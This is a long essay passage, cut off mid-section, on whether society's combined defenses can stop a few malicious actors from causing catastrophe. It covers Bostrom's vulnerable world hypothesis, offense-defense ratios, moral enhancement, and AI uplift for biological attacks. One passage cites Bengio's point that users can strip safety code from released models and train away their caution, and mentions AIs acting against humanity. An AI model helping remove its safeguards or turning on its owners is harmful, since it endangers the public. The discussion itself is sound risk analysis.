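# Whether Strong Defenses Overall Protect Against Catastrophic Misuse by a Few Malicious People

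## The claim that many defenders can stop a few attackers

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a technology to cause harm on the scale of a country or the whole world. States have had that power since the first large nuclear arsenals. The newer worry is that cheaper biotechnology, better hacking tools or artificial intelligence (AI) might give rare malicious actors, meaning the few people or small groups who intend mass harm, the means to cause it. The two most discussed cases are a cyber attack on essential systems and a pandemic caused by the deliberate release of an engineered pathogen.

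Almost everyone wants to prevent catastrophic misuse by a few malicious people. Governments, software companies, hospitals, laboratories and private citizens together have far more money, skill and computing power than any terrorist cell. Their combined protective resources make up a society's aggregate defensive capability. Executives and researchers disagree about whether this advantage protects people when a single attacker could cause a catastrophe. The answer affects much of AI policy, especially whether companies should release open-weight models, which are AI models whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

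### The case for the majority

The best-known version of this claim comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI. In January 2024, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, TIME asked him why he was sure that attackers would not have the advantage. LeCun said the technology could be kept secret or spread as widely as possible, and he favored spreading it so that progress is fast and "the bad guys always trail behind". Then, he said, "it's my good AI against your bad AI", and smarter good AIs would defeat the bad ones. He compared this to the role of police and armies. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which openly released AI would remove. LeCun replied that the police keep their legal monopoly even though many Americans own very powerful weapons.

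He also relied on a RAND Corporation study which, by his account, found that the models of the day gave no help with bioweapons, and he conceded that future systems were "a different story". His policy argument does not depend on the RAND result, only on defenders staying ahead.

According to TIME, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that if everyone has similar generations of models, governments and institutions can use their greater computing power to hold less sophisticated attackers in check. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute responded in the same article that not all large actors are benevolent. Zuckerberg makes his case most fully in *The Future is for Everyone*, an August 2026 letter from Meta. He writes that defenders will have the computing power to "generate significantly more intelligence from the same models", and will sometimes have better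 models too. He argues that if only one person had superhuman hacking ability, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone has it, the owners of each system use it to find and repair their own flaws. He also wants AI companies to give the government partly trained versions of new models, so that its engineers can strengthen critical systems before the public gets access.

The case for this claim is serious. Few people want mass harm, and those who do have little money and few computers. Defenders can run the same models for longer and on more machines. They can also share what they find, and a repair to a widely used program helps everyone who installs it. Each advance in AI should then help defenders more than attackers, and attacks should fail increasingly often.

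History gives some support to the claim that many defenders can stop a few attackers. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) uses the historical record to answer a worry it caricatures as "it will only take one crazy person to destroy the world." Computing became roughly ten million times cheaper after the 1970s, but cyber attackers did not overwhelm the internet. The price of reading a human genome fell about a millionfold without a visible rise in biological attacks. This is evidence against the view that each new technology favors attackers. It is weaker evidence about attacks that only need to work once, because nobody could study the record if civilization had already collapsed, and a few decades without a rare event are little evidence of how likely it is.

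### The reply that one success may be enough

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, has answered the claim several times. In his 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he granted that most humans may be compassionate and hold high ethical standards, but argued that a few people with violent or misguided intentions are enough to cause major harm if they have access to very dangerous technology. He accepted that a large and varied set of safe AIs would help against a dangerous one, but he would not rely on them alone.

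A year later, Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* addressed the claim that good AIs will win because there are more good people. He found two main flaws in it. The first is that a well-meaning owner does not guarantee a well-behaved AI, a control problem that would exist even without terrorists. The second, which bears directly on misuse, is that a majority does not automatically defeat a minority, because the minority will choose a form of attack that favors the attacker. His example is a biological weapon, which its makers can prepare in secret and release all at once, leaving everyone else to search for a cure while the disease spreads.

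Bengio, writing about AIs that act against humanity, noted that human armies have mostly avoided biological weapons for fear that the disease would spread back to them. That fear restrains states and most terrorists, but not a person who does not mind dying. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he pointed out that some people might want humanity to disappear. He added that nobody can keep a published model from them, since a user can delete its safety code or train away its caution.

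Zuckerberg's letter drew a similar objection within days. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute wrote that nothing assures a stable equilibrium in which the law-abiding majority cancels out a malicious minority, and that reaching one might involve a period of great damage. He also stressed the letter's treatment of biology, which he read as an exemption from the general strategy. That reading is a little unfair, since Zuckerberg asks for "additional humility" on biological risk and still expects faster science to be the long-run answer. But he does add limits on the physical production of harmful materials. Those limits keep materials from attackers, and they would be unnecessary if superior intelligence on the defending side were enough.

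### What the offense-defense balance measures

Both camps appeal to the offense-defense balance, a term from military studies. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes it as the comparative investment each side needs to win, and cites a 1998 article by Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann as an early formal treatment. As a ratio, it is the attacker's cost of reaching an objective divided by the defender's cost of preventing it. If an attack costs three times as much as the defense that would stop it, the balance is 3:1 and favors the defender. A ratio below one favors the attacker.

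A 2026 essay by The Course Correct on misconceptions about the idea uses imaginary countries to show how easily the balance changes. Countryland wants half the territory of its mountainous neighbor, Nationplace, and the mountains make the balance 3:1. If Countryland wants all of Nationplace, Nationplace's small population has to spread out to defend it, and the balance drops to 1:1. If Countryland instead attacks Stateground, which has a long exposed coast, the balance is 1:2. If Nationplace, which has built its army for attack, tries to take half of Countryland, the balance is 1:6. The technology is the same in all four cases. A statement such as "AI favors defense" therefore means little unless it specifies the attacker's goal, the kind of conflict, and the two parties.

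An improvement in one conflict can even make another worse. Later in the same essay, Countryland builds impenetrable walls. Stateground has secretly stockpiled a contagious pathogen but has never dared to use it for fear of infecting its own people. It loses that fear because the walls would keep the disease inside Countryland.

When the attacker is a lone individual, society is always the defender, but the balance between offense and defense still differs by field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may widen it. The evidence on cyberattacks is more mixed. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) lists the usual reasons for expecting attackers to win: they need one working exploit while defenders must prevent every attack, repairs are slow and expensive, failed attempts are easy to repeat, and defenders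 have to keep their services running. The researchers then set AI agents against each other in contests where each team attacked its rivals' computers and protected its own. When they counted a defense as successful only if it also kept the service available, they found no statistically significant difference between the two sides. This is good evidence that attackers don't inevitably have the advantage, but it is less reassuring when there are many attackers, because near-parity in a single contest gives the attacker a fair chance each time.

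Neither a good nor a bad cost ratio settles whether many defenders can stop a few attackers, because the defenders' greater total resources must protect the particular target the attacker chooses. Suppose the balance is 1:6, so defenders need $6 million to stop an attacker who has $1 million. A rich society could easily afford that. But if 10,000 targets would serve the attacker equally well, and nobody knows which one the attacker will choose, protecting them all costs $60 billion. Even at 3:1 in the defenders' favor, it costs about $3.3 billion. The number of targets matters more here than the ratio does. Some defenses are an exception, because one good vaccine or software repair can protect every target at little extra cost.

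### The vulnerable world hypothesis

If defenses fail, the worst outcome could be the destruction of civilization. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

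Bostrom hypothesizes that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is roughly the present condition, in which states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that over 99 percent of people strongly oppose, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people with the most extreme motives, who would act to destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them.

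An event counts as "devastation" if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting more than a decade. This threshold is well short of extinction. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He sorts vulnerabilities into several types. Some arise because powerful states have an incentive to strike first, some because millions of ordinary people each do a little damage, and some by accident. The type that concerns rare attackers, Type-1, involves a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. In his thought experiment, "easy nukes", physics turned out differently and anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with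 a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. One user could not wreck civilization, but hundreds of people would each destroy a city, and the combined damage would wreck it.

A weapon can be harder to make than this and still create a Type-1 vulnerability. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people must work for a year. In the first, they make one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably survive in that world, and it might not count as vulnerable. In the second, they make a biological agent that can kill billions with a single release. That world would count as vulnerable, because only one group anywhere has to finish the job. Bostrom mentions Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, and al-Qaeda as groups that sought such weapons and would probably have used them.

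Moderate harm that is very easy to cause and extreme harm that is moderately easy to cause can both reach Bostrom's threshold. With 8.3 billion people alive, 15 percent is about 1.25 billion. A weapon that kills a million people per use reaches the threshold after about 1,250 successful attacks, so it has to be easy enough for more than a thousand people to succeed with it. A weapon that kills 1.25 billion reaches it after one attack, even if it is so hard to use that only one group in the world ever succeeds.

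Attacks that destroy one city at a time give warning, and Bostrom expects that after the first few, governments would find the political will for drastic measures that nobody would have accepted before. A single release that kills billions would leave no time to adopt such measures.

### Harms that add up, and harms that one event completes

Most crime causes harm that accumulates over many incidents. A bank that stops 99.9 percent of a million fraudulent payments still lets a thousand through, but it covers the loss, raises its fees a little and improves its filters. Halving the rate of successful fraud halves the damage. Averages describe this kind of harm well, and the claim that many defenders can stop a few attackers mostly holds for it.

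Blocking the same 99.9 percent of attacks gives less protection when one successful attack completes the harm. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches a related result in a mathematical model of finance. In the model, defensive AI extends protection against ordinary, reversible losses, but it protects against irreversible failures of the whole system only if defenders direct it at prevention. The paper concludes that AI may favor defense in most cases and offense in the most extreme ones. The model covers financial systems, so it does not prove anything about pathogens, but the same reasoning applies to them, because detecting a harm early helps only if something can still be saved.

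A short formula captures the difference. Suppose that there are M independent attempts and that each succeeds with probability q. One attempt fails with probability 1 - q, so all of them fail with probability (1 - q)^M. The probability P of at least one success is whatever remains:

P = 1 - (1 - q)^M

| Attempts (M) | Chance that each succeeds (q) | Chance of at least one success (P) |
|---|---|---|
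| 700 | 1 in 1,000 | about 50% |
| 700 | 1 in 10,000 | about 7% |
| 7,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 99.9% |
| 7,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 50% |

If a defense stops 999 out of 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one of 700 attempts succeeds is about 50 percent. Making the defense ten times better lowers that risk to about 7 percent, a large gain but still alarming if the event would kill a billion people. To get the risk below 1 percent, defenders would have to reduce each attempt's chance of success to about 1 in 70,000. Stronger defenses always help, but how much they help depends on how many people are trying. The lower half of the table shows that when attempts are very numerous, the same tenfold improvement only reduces the risk from near-certainty to about 50 percent.

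The formula gives every attempt the same chance of success, but real attackers vary widely. If 699 of the 700 attempts are hopeless and one, by a skilled and well-equipped group, has a 70 percent chance, the average is still 1 in 1,000, but the probability of a catastrophe rises from 50 to 70 percent. Defenders who look only at the average attacker will miss this. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, although attackers may copy one another or all run into the same obstacle.

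In his 2023 FAQ, Bengio suggested splitting the risk from very advanced AI into separate questions and multiplying the answers: whether a midsize company could afford to build such a system, whether someone would then give it a catastrophic goal or lose control of it, and whether existing defenses would fail. For misuse by rare attackers, M and q come from a chain of five conditions: someone must be willing to cause mass harm, that person must be an empowered actor (someone with the means to cause it, whatever their intentions), the authorities must fail to intercept the preparations, the target's defenses must fail to block the attack, and the harm must go uncontained once it has begun.

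The first two links largely set the number of attempts, and the other three set q, the chance that an attempt succeeds. If interception, blocking and containment each miss one attempt in ten, and their failures are independent, then q is 1 in 1,000, the figure in the first row of the table. None of the three has to be nearly perfect to achieve this. But if one of them cannot stop a particular kind of attack at all, such as a pathogen that no target has a barrier against, q rises to 1 in 100 for that kind of attack, and 700 such attempts would almost certainly include a success.

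## What better average intentions do to the number of willing attackers

Every deliberate attack needs someone willing to carry it out, so a society might hope to protect itself by making people less hostile. It could try better schools, better mental health care or, as some philosophers propose, drugs that strengthen moral feeling. If hostility fell across the whole population, fewer people should want to cause mass harm, and fewer should attempt it.

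Bostrom calls this approach preference modification, and he expects little from it against Type-1 vulnerabilities, in which a technology makes mass destruction easy for individuals or small groups. In some cases a single person with the wrong motives is enough, so shrinking the apocalyptic residual doesn't help unless it reaches zero. Other cases, such as "easy nukes", might require a willing bomber in each of several hundred cities, but Bostrom considers even that a very low bar.

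### Why halving the residual might cut the risk by only 5 to 10 percent

Bostrom writes that halving the apocalyptic residual would plausibly reduce Type-1 risk by 5 or 10 percent. His reason is that nobody knows how destructive a future technology would be. If it lets an average person kill at least a million people, he thinks the true figure is about as likely to be one million as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. The number of attackers needed for devastation is then uncertain across several powers of ten, each about equally likely (a log-uniform distribution).

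Bostrom gives no formula, but one follows from his assumption. Let R be the number of people in the residual, and suppose that each of them carries out one successful attack. Let N be the number of successful attacks that would devastate civilization, which could lie anywhere from 1 up to some limit L that is at least as large as R. Devastation happens if N is no larger than R. On a logarithmic scale, the probability of that is the share of the scale that lies below R:

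P(devastation) = log R / log L

Halving R subtracts log 2 from the top of this fraction, because log(R/2) = log R - log 2. The limit L cancels out, and the risk falls by the proportion

log 2 / log R

This is 10 percent if R is 1,000 and 5 percent if R is a million, because it takes about ten doublings to get from 1 to 1,000 and about twenty to get from 1 to a million. Halving the residual undoes one doubling. The halving prevents devastation only if N lies between R/2 and R, so that there were enough attackers before the change and too few after it.

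Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom suggests that no threat of punishment would deter some people, who may number more than one in a million. One in a million of today's population is about 8,300 people, and for that many people the formula gives a reduction in risk of about 8 percent. Even a tenfold cut, to 830 people, would lower the risk by only about 26 percent.

These figures may be too generous. The least deadly weapon on Bostrom's list would devastate civilization after about 1,250 attacks. If 8,300 people would all succeed, halving their number to 4,150 would still leave more than enough attackers in every case he lists, so it would have no benefit. His estimate therefore fits best if about a thousand people or fewer would succeed.

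### Where fewer willing people do help

Bostrom's estimate applies to a world where a Type-1 vulnerability already exists and devastation is therefore extremely likely. Before that point, attempts are few and most fail. If a single success is enough to cause devastation, the same formula applies in both situations. The probability of at least one success is P = 1 - (1 - q)^M, where q is each attempt's chance of success and M is the number of attempts. In this table, q is 1 in 1,000.

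| Attempts (M) | Chance of at least one success | Chance after halving M | Relative fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 1% | about 50% |
| 700 | 50% | 30% | about 41% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 91.8% | about 8% |

With 20 attempts, a success is so unlikely that halving the number of attempts removes almost exactly half of the risk. With 5,000 attempts, defenders should expect about five successes. Halving the attempts still leaves an expected two or three, and one is enough to cause a catastrophe. So preference modification works well when the danger is remote, but does little once a success is likely.

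Some evidence suggests that the danger from small groups was still remote a few years ago. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that individuals and small groups were becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computers. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked for a strong trend in the damage done by small actors and not found one. Both wrote before today's AI models existed, and a flat historical trend is weak evidence about a technology not yet invented. But if the danger is still remote, the world is closer to the top row of the table than to the bottom one, and each potential attacker who loses interest makes a large difference.

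Having fewer attackers also gives defenders more time. If it cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 2 percent a year to 1 percent, the average wait for one rises from 50 years to 100. The chance of a catastrophe within a century falls only from 87 to 63 percent, but defenders have 50 more years on average to build protection. Bostrom similarly thinks that slowing dangerous research by even a month could matter if the risk is high until defenses are ready.

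### How far a better average thins the extreme

Halving the residual is an assumption. A campaign to make people kinder would act on the whole population, and how much it would reduce the number of extremely hostile people depends on how hostility varies from person to person.

Suppose that hostility follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes height, and that the apocalyptic residual is the most hostile one in a million people. These people are at least about 4.75 standard deviations above the average. If everyone became less hostile by half a standard deviation, the share of people above the old average would fall from 50 percent to 31 percent, but the residual would shrink about thirteenfold, from 8,300 people to roughly 620. This is because anyone as hostile as the old residual would now be at least 5.25 standard deviations above the new average, and only about one in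 13 million people is. A shift of only about 0.14 standard deviations would halve the residual.

This is the best argument for trying to improve average intentions. It is more optimistic than Bostrom's discussion, which does not consider that a small improvement in the average might greatly reduce the number of people at the extreme. Under his logarithmic assumption, though, cutting the number of willing people from 8,300 to 620 would reduce the risk by only about 29 percent.

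The thirteenfold figure also depends heavily on assuming a bell curve, and nobody has measured hostility five standard deviations from the average. If hostility instead followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and thicker tails, the same shift of half a standard deviation would only halve the number of willing attackers. The spread matters even with a bell curve. If the average improved by half a standard deviation but society also became more polarized, a roughly 11 percent increase in the spread would be enough to keep the number of one-in-a-million attackers as high as before.

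Extreme motives may also have causes other than ordinary unfriendliness. Bostrom's list of reasons why someone might destroy a city includes ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusions and curiosity about what would happen. A campaign that makes most people more considerate might not affect someone with a delusion that the world must end. Bostrom also expects the number of willing people to rise after a first attack, because everyone would then know that such an act is possible. Most of those people would have been harmless the year before, so a survey taken before the attack could miss them.

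### The debate over moral enhancement

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu proposed the most ambitious form of preference modification in 2008, when they called for research into moral bioenhancement, meaning drugs, genetic changes or other biological methods that make people more altruistic and fair. They argued that causing great harm is much easier than doing equally great good, and that scientific progress lets ever smaller groups harm millions of people. Making people more intelligent, they thought, would speed that up. Even if only a tiny fraction of humanity wants to cause such harm, a huge population is bound to contain some people who do. Since no strong enough moral enhancement exists or is likely to exist soon, they concluded that scientific progress is in this one respect for the worse. John Harris's *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) quotes the argument in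 full before attacking it.

Persson and Savulescu concluded that a safe and effective treatment should be compulsory, because the people who most need it are the least likely to volunteer. They are right that it matters who volunteers. If 90 percent of humanity took the treatment but all 8,300 members of the residual declined, the residual would not shrink. According to *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (2014), a review of the debate, the philosopher David DeGrazia shared their worry that a small number of people could increasingly acquire the means to inflict terrible harm.

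Harris objects that the plan fails by its own standard. Its supporters want to eliminate a danger that exists if "only one malevolent person escapes", but the treatment they propose would only reduce malevolence, even if everyone took it. He adds that foolish or careless people can also cause disasters, and that waiting for moral enhancement before improving human intelligence would mean losing lives that faster science could save.

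He also denies that harming is easier than helping. In 2009 a passenger named Jasper Schuringa stopped a man from blowing up an airliner with 290 people on board, and vaccination has saved millions. If saving people were as easy as killing them, a large number of kind people could make up for a few killers. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, reply that chances like Schuringa's are very rare, while chances to do harm are constant. They compare a human life to a house of cards, which stands only while nearly every card stays in place and collapses when someone removes one. Eradicating smallpox took a ten-year program that had to reach every country. Their argument is stronger, at least for individuals, because a kind person can prevent a catastrophe only by being in the right place, and the attacker chooses that place.

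Their answer to the objection about the few who escape treatment is weaker. They say that moral enhancement is necessary to remove the danger, that they never meant it to be sufficient, and that they want it alongside better science. By saying so they avoid inconsistency but concede most of what Bostrom and Harris claim, since something else would have to stop the people whom the treatment fails to change. They also admit that the techniques are not close and that finding them will take "quite possibly too much time".

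Gibson (2020), in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, offers a different answer, based on herd immunity. When enough people are immune to a disease, it stops spreading, which protects even the unvaccinated. Gibson argues that bad behavior also spreads from person to person, so a voluntary program could improve people who refuse the treatment if enough others accept it. Nobody knows what share would be enough. One of Gibson's main examples is a study of rudeness at work, in which people who had been treated rudely were then rude to third parties. Rudeness is very different from mass murder, but violent ideologies would gain fewer recruits if fewer people were receptive to them. The argument doesn't cover someone who comes to such an ideology alone. Gibson accepts that herd immunity would not directly stop determined individuals or small groups, and would leave them to the police and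 counterterrorism agencies, which could then concentrate on fewer cases.

Better average intentions could also help indirectly, by changing society as a whole. In *The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu answer the legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz, who doubted that changing individuals would change society. They agree that improving a few people, even powerful ones, would probably not be enough, but they argue that improving most people would change how the whole society works. Bostrom similarly allows in a footnote that if many people became slightly more benevolent, society might become cooperative enough to support stronger institutions, which could stop attackers who had not become more benevolent themselves. This benefit is more believable than a direct cut in the residual number of willing attackers, because it depends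 on the majority, whom a general program can influence.

All of this assumes a treatment that works. In *A Debate about Moral Enhancement* (2015), Harris and Savulescu agree on more than their articles suggest. Savulescu said that it would take only one person out of seven billion to choose a biological weapon over a rifle. He argued that society should require any enhancement that was very effective, safe and uncontroversially good, just as it requires schooling. Harris accepted that there might be good reasons to require such an enhancement, but he doubted that the available methods would meet those conditions. A drug that increases sympathy might make people help whoever is in front of them and neglect strangers far away, and a drug that reduces aggression might leave a parent unable to defend a child.

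Experiments give his doubts some support. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* (2017), which reviews attempts to change moral behavior by stimulating the brain from outside the skull, concludes that the technique is likely to affect particular mental capacities rather than morality as a whole. More empathy may make people treat their own group better but retaliate more harshly against outsiders. That could increase the risk of mass harm, since many people who have planned massacres were devoted to a group of their own.

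### What is known about people who want to kill everyone

Any estimate of R should start from real people, and *Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn 2026) reviews the small literature on them. In two papers from 2018, the philosopher Émile Torres proposed asking who would press a button that instantly killed every human being. This test excludes most terrorists. A rebel who wants to free a country, for example, has no use for a weapon that kills everyone in it.

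Torres sorted the human beings who might press the button into four groups:

- Apocalyptic terrorists want to hasten a prophesied end of the world. James Ellison, who led an American far-right militia, believed that a race war would bring about the Second Coming of Christ.
- Some people conclude on moral grounds that no life is better than life with suffering. FJehn connects this view with efilism, the anti-natalist ideology behind the 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs.
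- Radical environmentalists such as the Gaia Liberation Front believe that the Earth would be better off without people.
- Others have private or mixed motives. Eric Harris, one of the two killers at Columbine High School in 1999, wrote in his diaries that he wanted to kill mankind.

These examples show that such motives exist and that they have little in common. A program that reduced racial hatred would not affect a person who thinks that all life is suffering. This suggests that extreme motives have several separate causes, although so few cases cannot rule out that general hostility contributes to all of them. FJehn also cites a study of British elections by Stevens and Banducci, which suggests that extremism may grow when people feel their security or values are threatened. If so, conditions that affect everyone can increase the number of extremists. But voting for an extreme party is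 very different from wanting everyone dead, and the study cannot show that the two rise together.

Later researchers have been skeptical of long lists of would-be destroyers. Kallenborn and Ackerman searched the literature in 2023 for groups with both the desire and the ability to destroy humanity and found none, as groups with the motive generally lacked the means. Meggitt warned in 2020 that calling a group apocalyptic produces false alarms, because organizations such as ISIS use talk of the end times to recruit or keep members, and how much they use it changes with their fortunes. Even Aum Shinrikyo, the standard example, may not belong on the list, since Juergensmeyer concluded from interviews that its members expected to survive an apocalypse and hold power in Japan.

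The button test is a poor way to count potential attackers. Pressing a button takes no effort, so the test counts people who might never spend a year preparing an attack, such as a teenager who would press it on a bad afternoon. It also leaves out some people who could devastate civilization, because Bostrom's threshold for devastation is well short of extinction. A group that wanted to kill two billion people and rule the survivors would not press the button but could still meet that threshold. Aum's members could have been dangerous on that scale without wanting human extinction.

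There is no reliable count of willing attackers. Kallenborn and Ackerman searched for groups that were both willing and able, and found none. Bostrom guesses that one person in a million is willing, which would be 8,300 people worldwide. Savulescu mentions that about 1 percent of people are psychopaths, which would be 83 million, but hardly any of them want to end civilization.

This uncertainty affects Bostrom's estimate fairly little, because the estimate depends only on the logarithm of R. Halving the residual cuts the risk by 15 percent if R is 100 and by about 4 percent if R is 83 million. The overall level of danger is far more sensitive. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, 20 attempts carry a 2 percent chance of one, while 5,000 make one nearly certain. Researchers can therefore be fairly confident that a modest change in motives would not remove an acute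 danger, but much less confident about whether the danger is acute.

### Well-meaning people who misjudge a risk

Better intentions offer even less protection against mistakes. Bostrom describes a problem that he and two colleagues named the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several people share the same goals and any one of them can act alone, for example by publishing a dangerous discovery. Each weighs the evidence separately and may get it wrong. The most mistaken member then decides what happens, because the others cannot undo the action. As the number of people grows, the probability that someone acts approaches one, even if acting is very unwise.

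The arithmetic is the same as for attackers. If 100 scientists each have a 1 percent chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 63 percent. All 100 may be entirely benevolent, and making them kinder would not change the figure because the errors are in their judgment.

Bostrom's historical example is *The Progressive*, an American magazine that published secrets about the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, thought that secrecy protected the nuclear establishment from criticism. He wanted a safer world, but whether or not he was right, his decision took effect without the agreement of people who thought he was wrong. Research on bird flu raises the same problem. In his debate with Savulescu in Belgrade, Harris said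 that two laboratories had made a strain of the virus that could spread through the air because they feared that one might arise naturally first. Both men worried that terrorists could learn from the work.

The remedy for this kind of error is to stop individuals from deciding alone. If the same 100 scientists agreed to publish only when a majority thought it safe, the chance of a wrong decision would be practically zero, as long as their errors were independent. Shared assumptions would weaken that protection, because a mistake the whole field makes would pass any vote.

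The curse also widens the group that defenders have to worry about. The astronomer Martin Rees warned that a global village will have its village idiots and that "just one could be too many". Harris used the remark to argue against moral enhancement, and Persson and Savulescu agreed that enhancement would not remove the dangers of negligence and incompetence. The apocalyptic residual does not include people who release a pathogen by accident, so changing its size does not affect that risk.

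### Screening while few people have the means

Bostrom makes one exception to his pessimism about motives. A dangerous technology may at first be hard to use and require special equipment, so for some years the only people able to use it might be those with biological expertise who work in a particular kind of laboratory. He argues that screening job applicants more closely could then make a meaningful difference, and that the delay would give governments time to prepare more lasting protection before the technology spreads.

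Suppose that 20,000 people work in such laboratories and that they are no more dangerous than anyone else. If one person in a million is willing to cause mass harm, there is a 2 percent chance that the laboratories employ even one such person. Screening that catches half of these people lowers the chance to 1 percent. Once the technology is easy enough for everyone to use, screening the whole world with the same accuracy would still miss about 4,150 people. Screening appears to work better in the laboratories because they employ so few people that probably none of them are willing attackers.

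The starting risk may be higher than 2 percent because laboratory workers are not a random sample, and someone who wants to cause mass harm may train for years to get access. That would make screening more valuable but also harder, because a patient applicant can learn what the examiners look for.

The same reasoning applies wherever very few people hold great power. Bostrom thinks a change of heart among a few leaders could greatly reduce the danger of war between nuclear states, though this would be hard to achieve. FJehn describes a proposal by Althaus and Baumann to keep people with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits out of powerful positions, and compares it to the checks high-security biological laboratories already carry out.

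In the United States, institutions that handle dangerous pathogens must assess the suitability of employees who will have access to them, and federal agencies also vet those employees. In 2019, Bostrom saw two weaknesses in this system. Countries do not coordinate their rules, so a malicious person can look for a job in a country with laxer checks. The rules also focus on access to physical samples, while information and technology are increasingly the greater concern. Background checks do not stop people who can do harm without first applying for a job.

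## How many people are able to cause mass harm, and what AI changes

The danger that background checks cannot prevent depends on how many people are able to cause mass harm and how many of them want to. At present, very few people have both the ability and the motive. AI might change this by giving expert help to people who already have the motive.

### Why motive and skill rarely meet

Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that such people are unlikely to want to kill at random, so ability and motive may even be negatively correlated. The disturbed loner who commits a school shooting probably lacks the ability to release a plague.

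The expected number of people able and willing to cause mass harm is the number who are able multiplied by the share of them who are willing. Suppose 100,000 people worldwide could make a pandemic pathogen and one in a million of them is willing, which is Bostrom's guess for humanity as a whole. The expected number is 0.1, so there is about a 10 percent chance that at least one such person exists. If trained people are only a tenth as likely as others to be willing, the chance falls to about 1 percent.

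Amodei fears that "a genius in everyone's pocket" would remove this protection. An AI model could guide a person of average ability through the work over weeks or months and help whenever something went wrong, much as technical support helps someone with a broken computer. As an illustration, suppose that ten million people gained the ability to cause mass harm and were as likely as anyone else to want to. The expected number of people both willing and able would be ten, a thousand times higher than in the more reassuring case above. The larger pool accounts for a factor of 100, and losing the link between skill and a stable life accounts for the other factor of ten.

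The main counterevidence is that many people already have relevant training and almost none of them attack anyone. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University, told the publication that people who have the skills don't necessarily want to use them.

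This is good evidence that willing experts are rare, but Amodei agrees that they are. At 10,000 a year, the country would have trained 250,000 people in 25 years. If one in a million of them were willing, as Bostrom guesses, we would expect only 0.25 willing people, so his guess also predicts few or no attacks. Under the statistical rule of three, an event that has not happened in n trials has a probability below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. Even if none of the 250,000 had ever attempted an attack, that would only rule out a willing share above about 12 in a million. The true limit is higher, because many biologists never work with pathogens.

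A share that small is harmless among 250,000 people but dangerous in a larger pool. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) cites a National Center for Education Statistics estimate that Americans received 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. At that rate, they would receive about 3.3 million such degrees in 25 years. If AI made all of those graduates as capable as specialists, there would be about three dangerous people if one in a million were willing to cause mass harm, and about 40 if 12 in a million were.

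Amodei thinks the best objection, which he says he has rarely seen raised, is that even if AI made a biological attack feasible, the people it helped might not attempt one. Violent individuals may find a disease unappealing because it could infect them, is hard to aim at particular people and doesn't suit military fantasies. An attack would also take months of careful work, and most disturbed people may not have the patience for it.

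He replies that this is flimsy protection, since disturbed people's motives can change for any reason or none, and ideological terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers will put in years of effort. He says he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he worries about the total risk across millions of people and several years. His reply is stronger for groups than for loners. Kallenborn and Ackerman found that groups with the motive generally lack the means, which will stop being reassuring if the means become easy to get.

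### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had the motive to cause mass harm, a great deal of money, and members with scientific training. In the early 1990s it tried to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax but killed nobody. In 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 14 people, far fewer than it intended. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that Aum had not worked out where and how to release the sarin. According to the article, the group's original plan could have killed hundreds of people.

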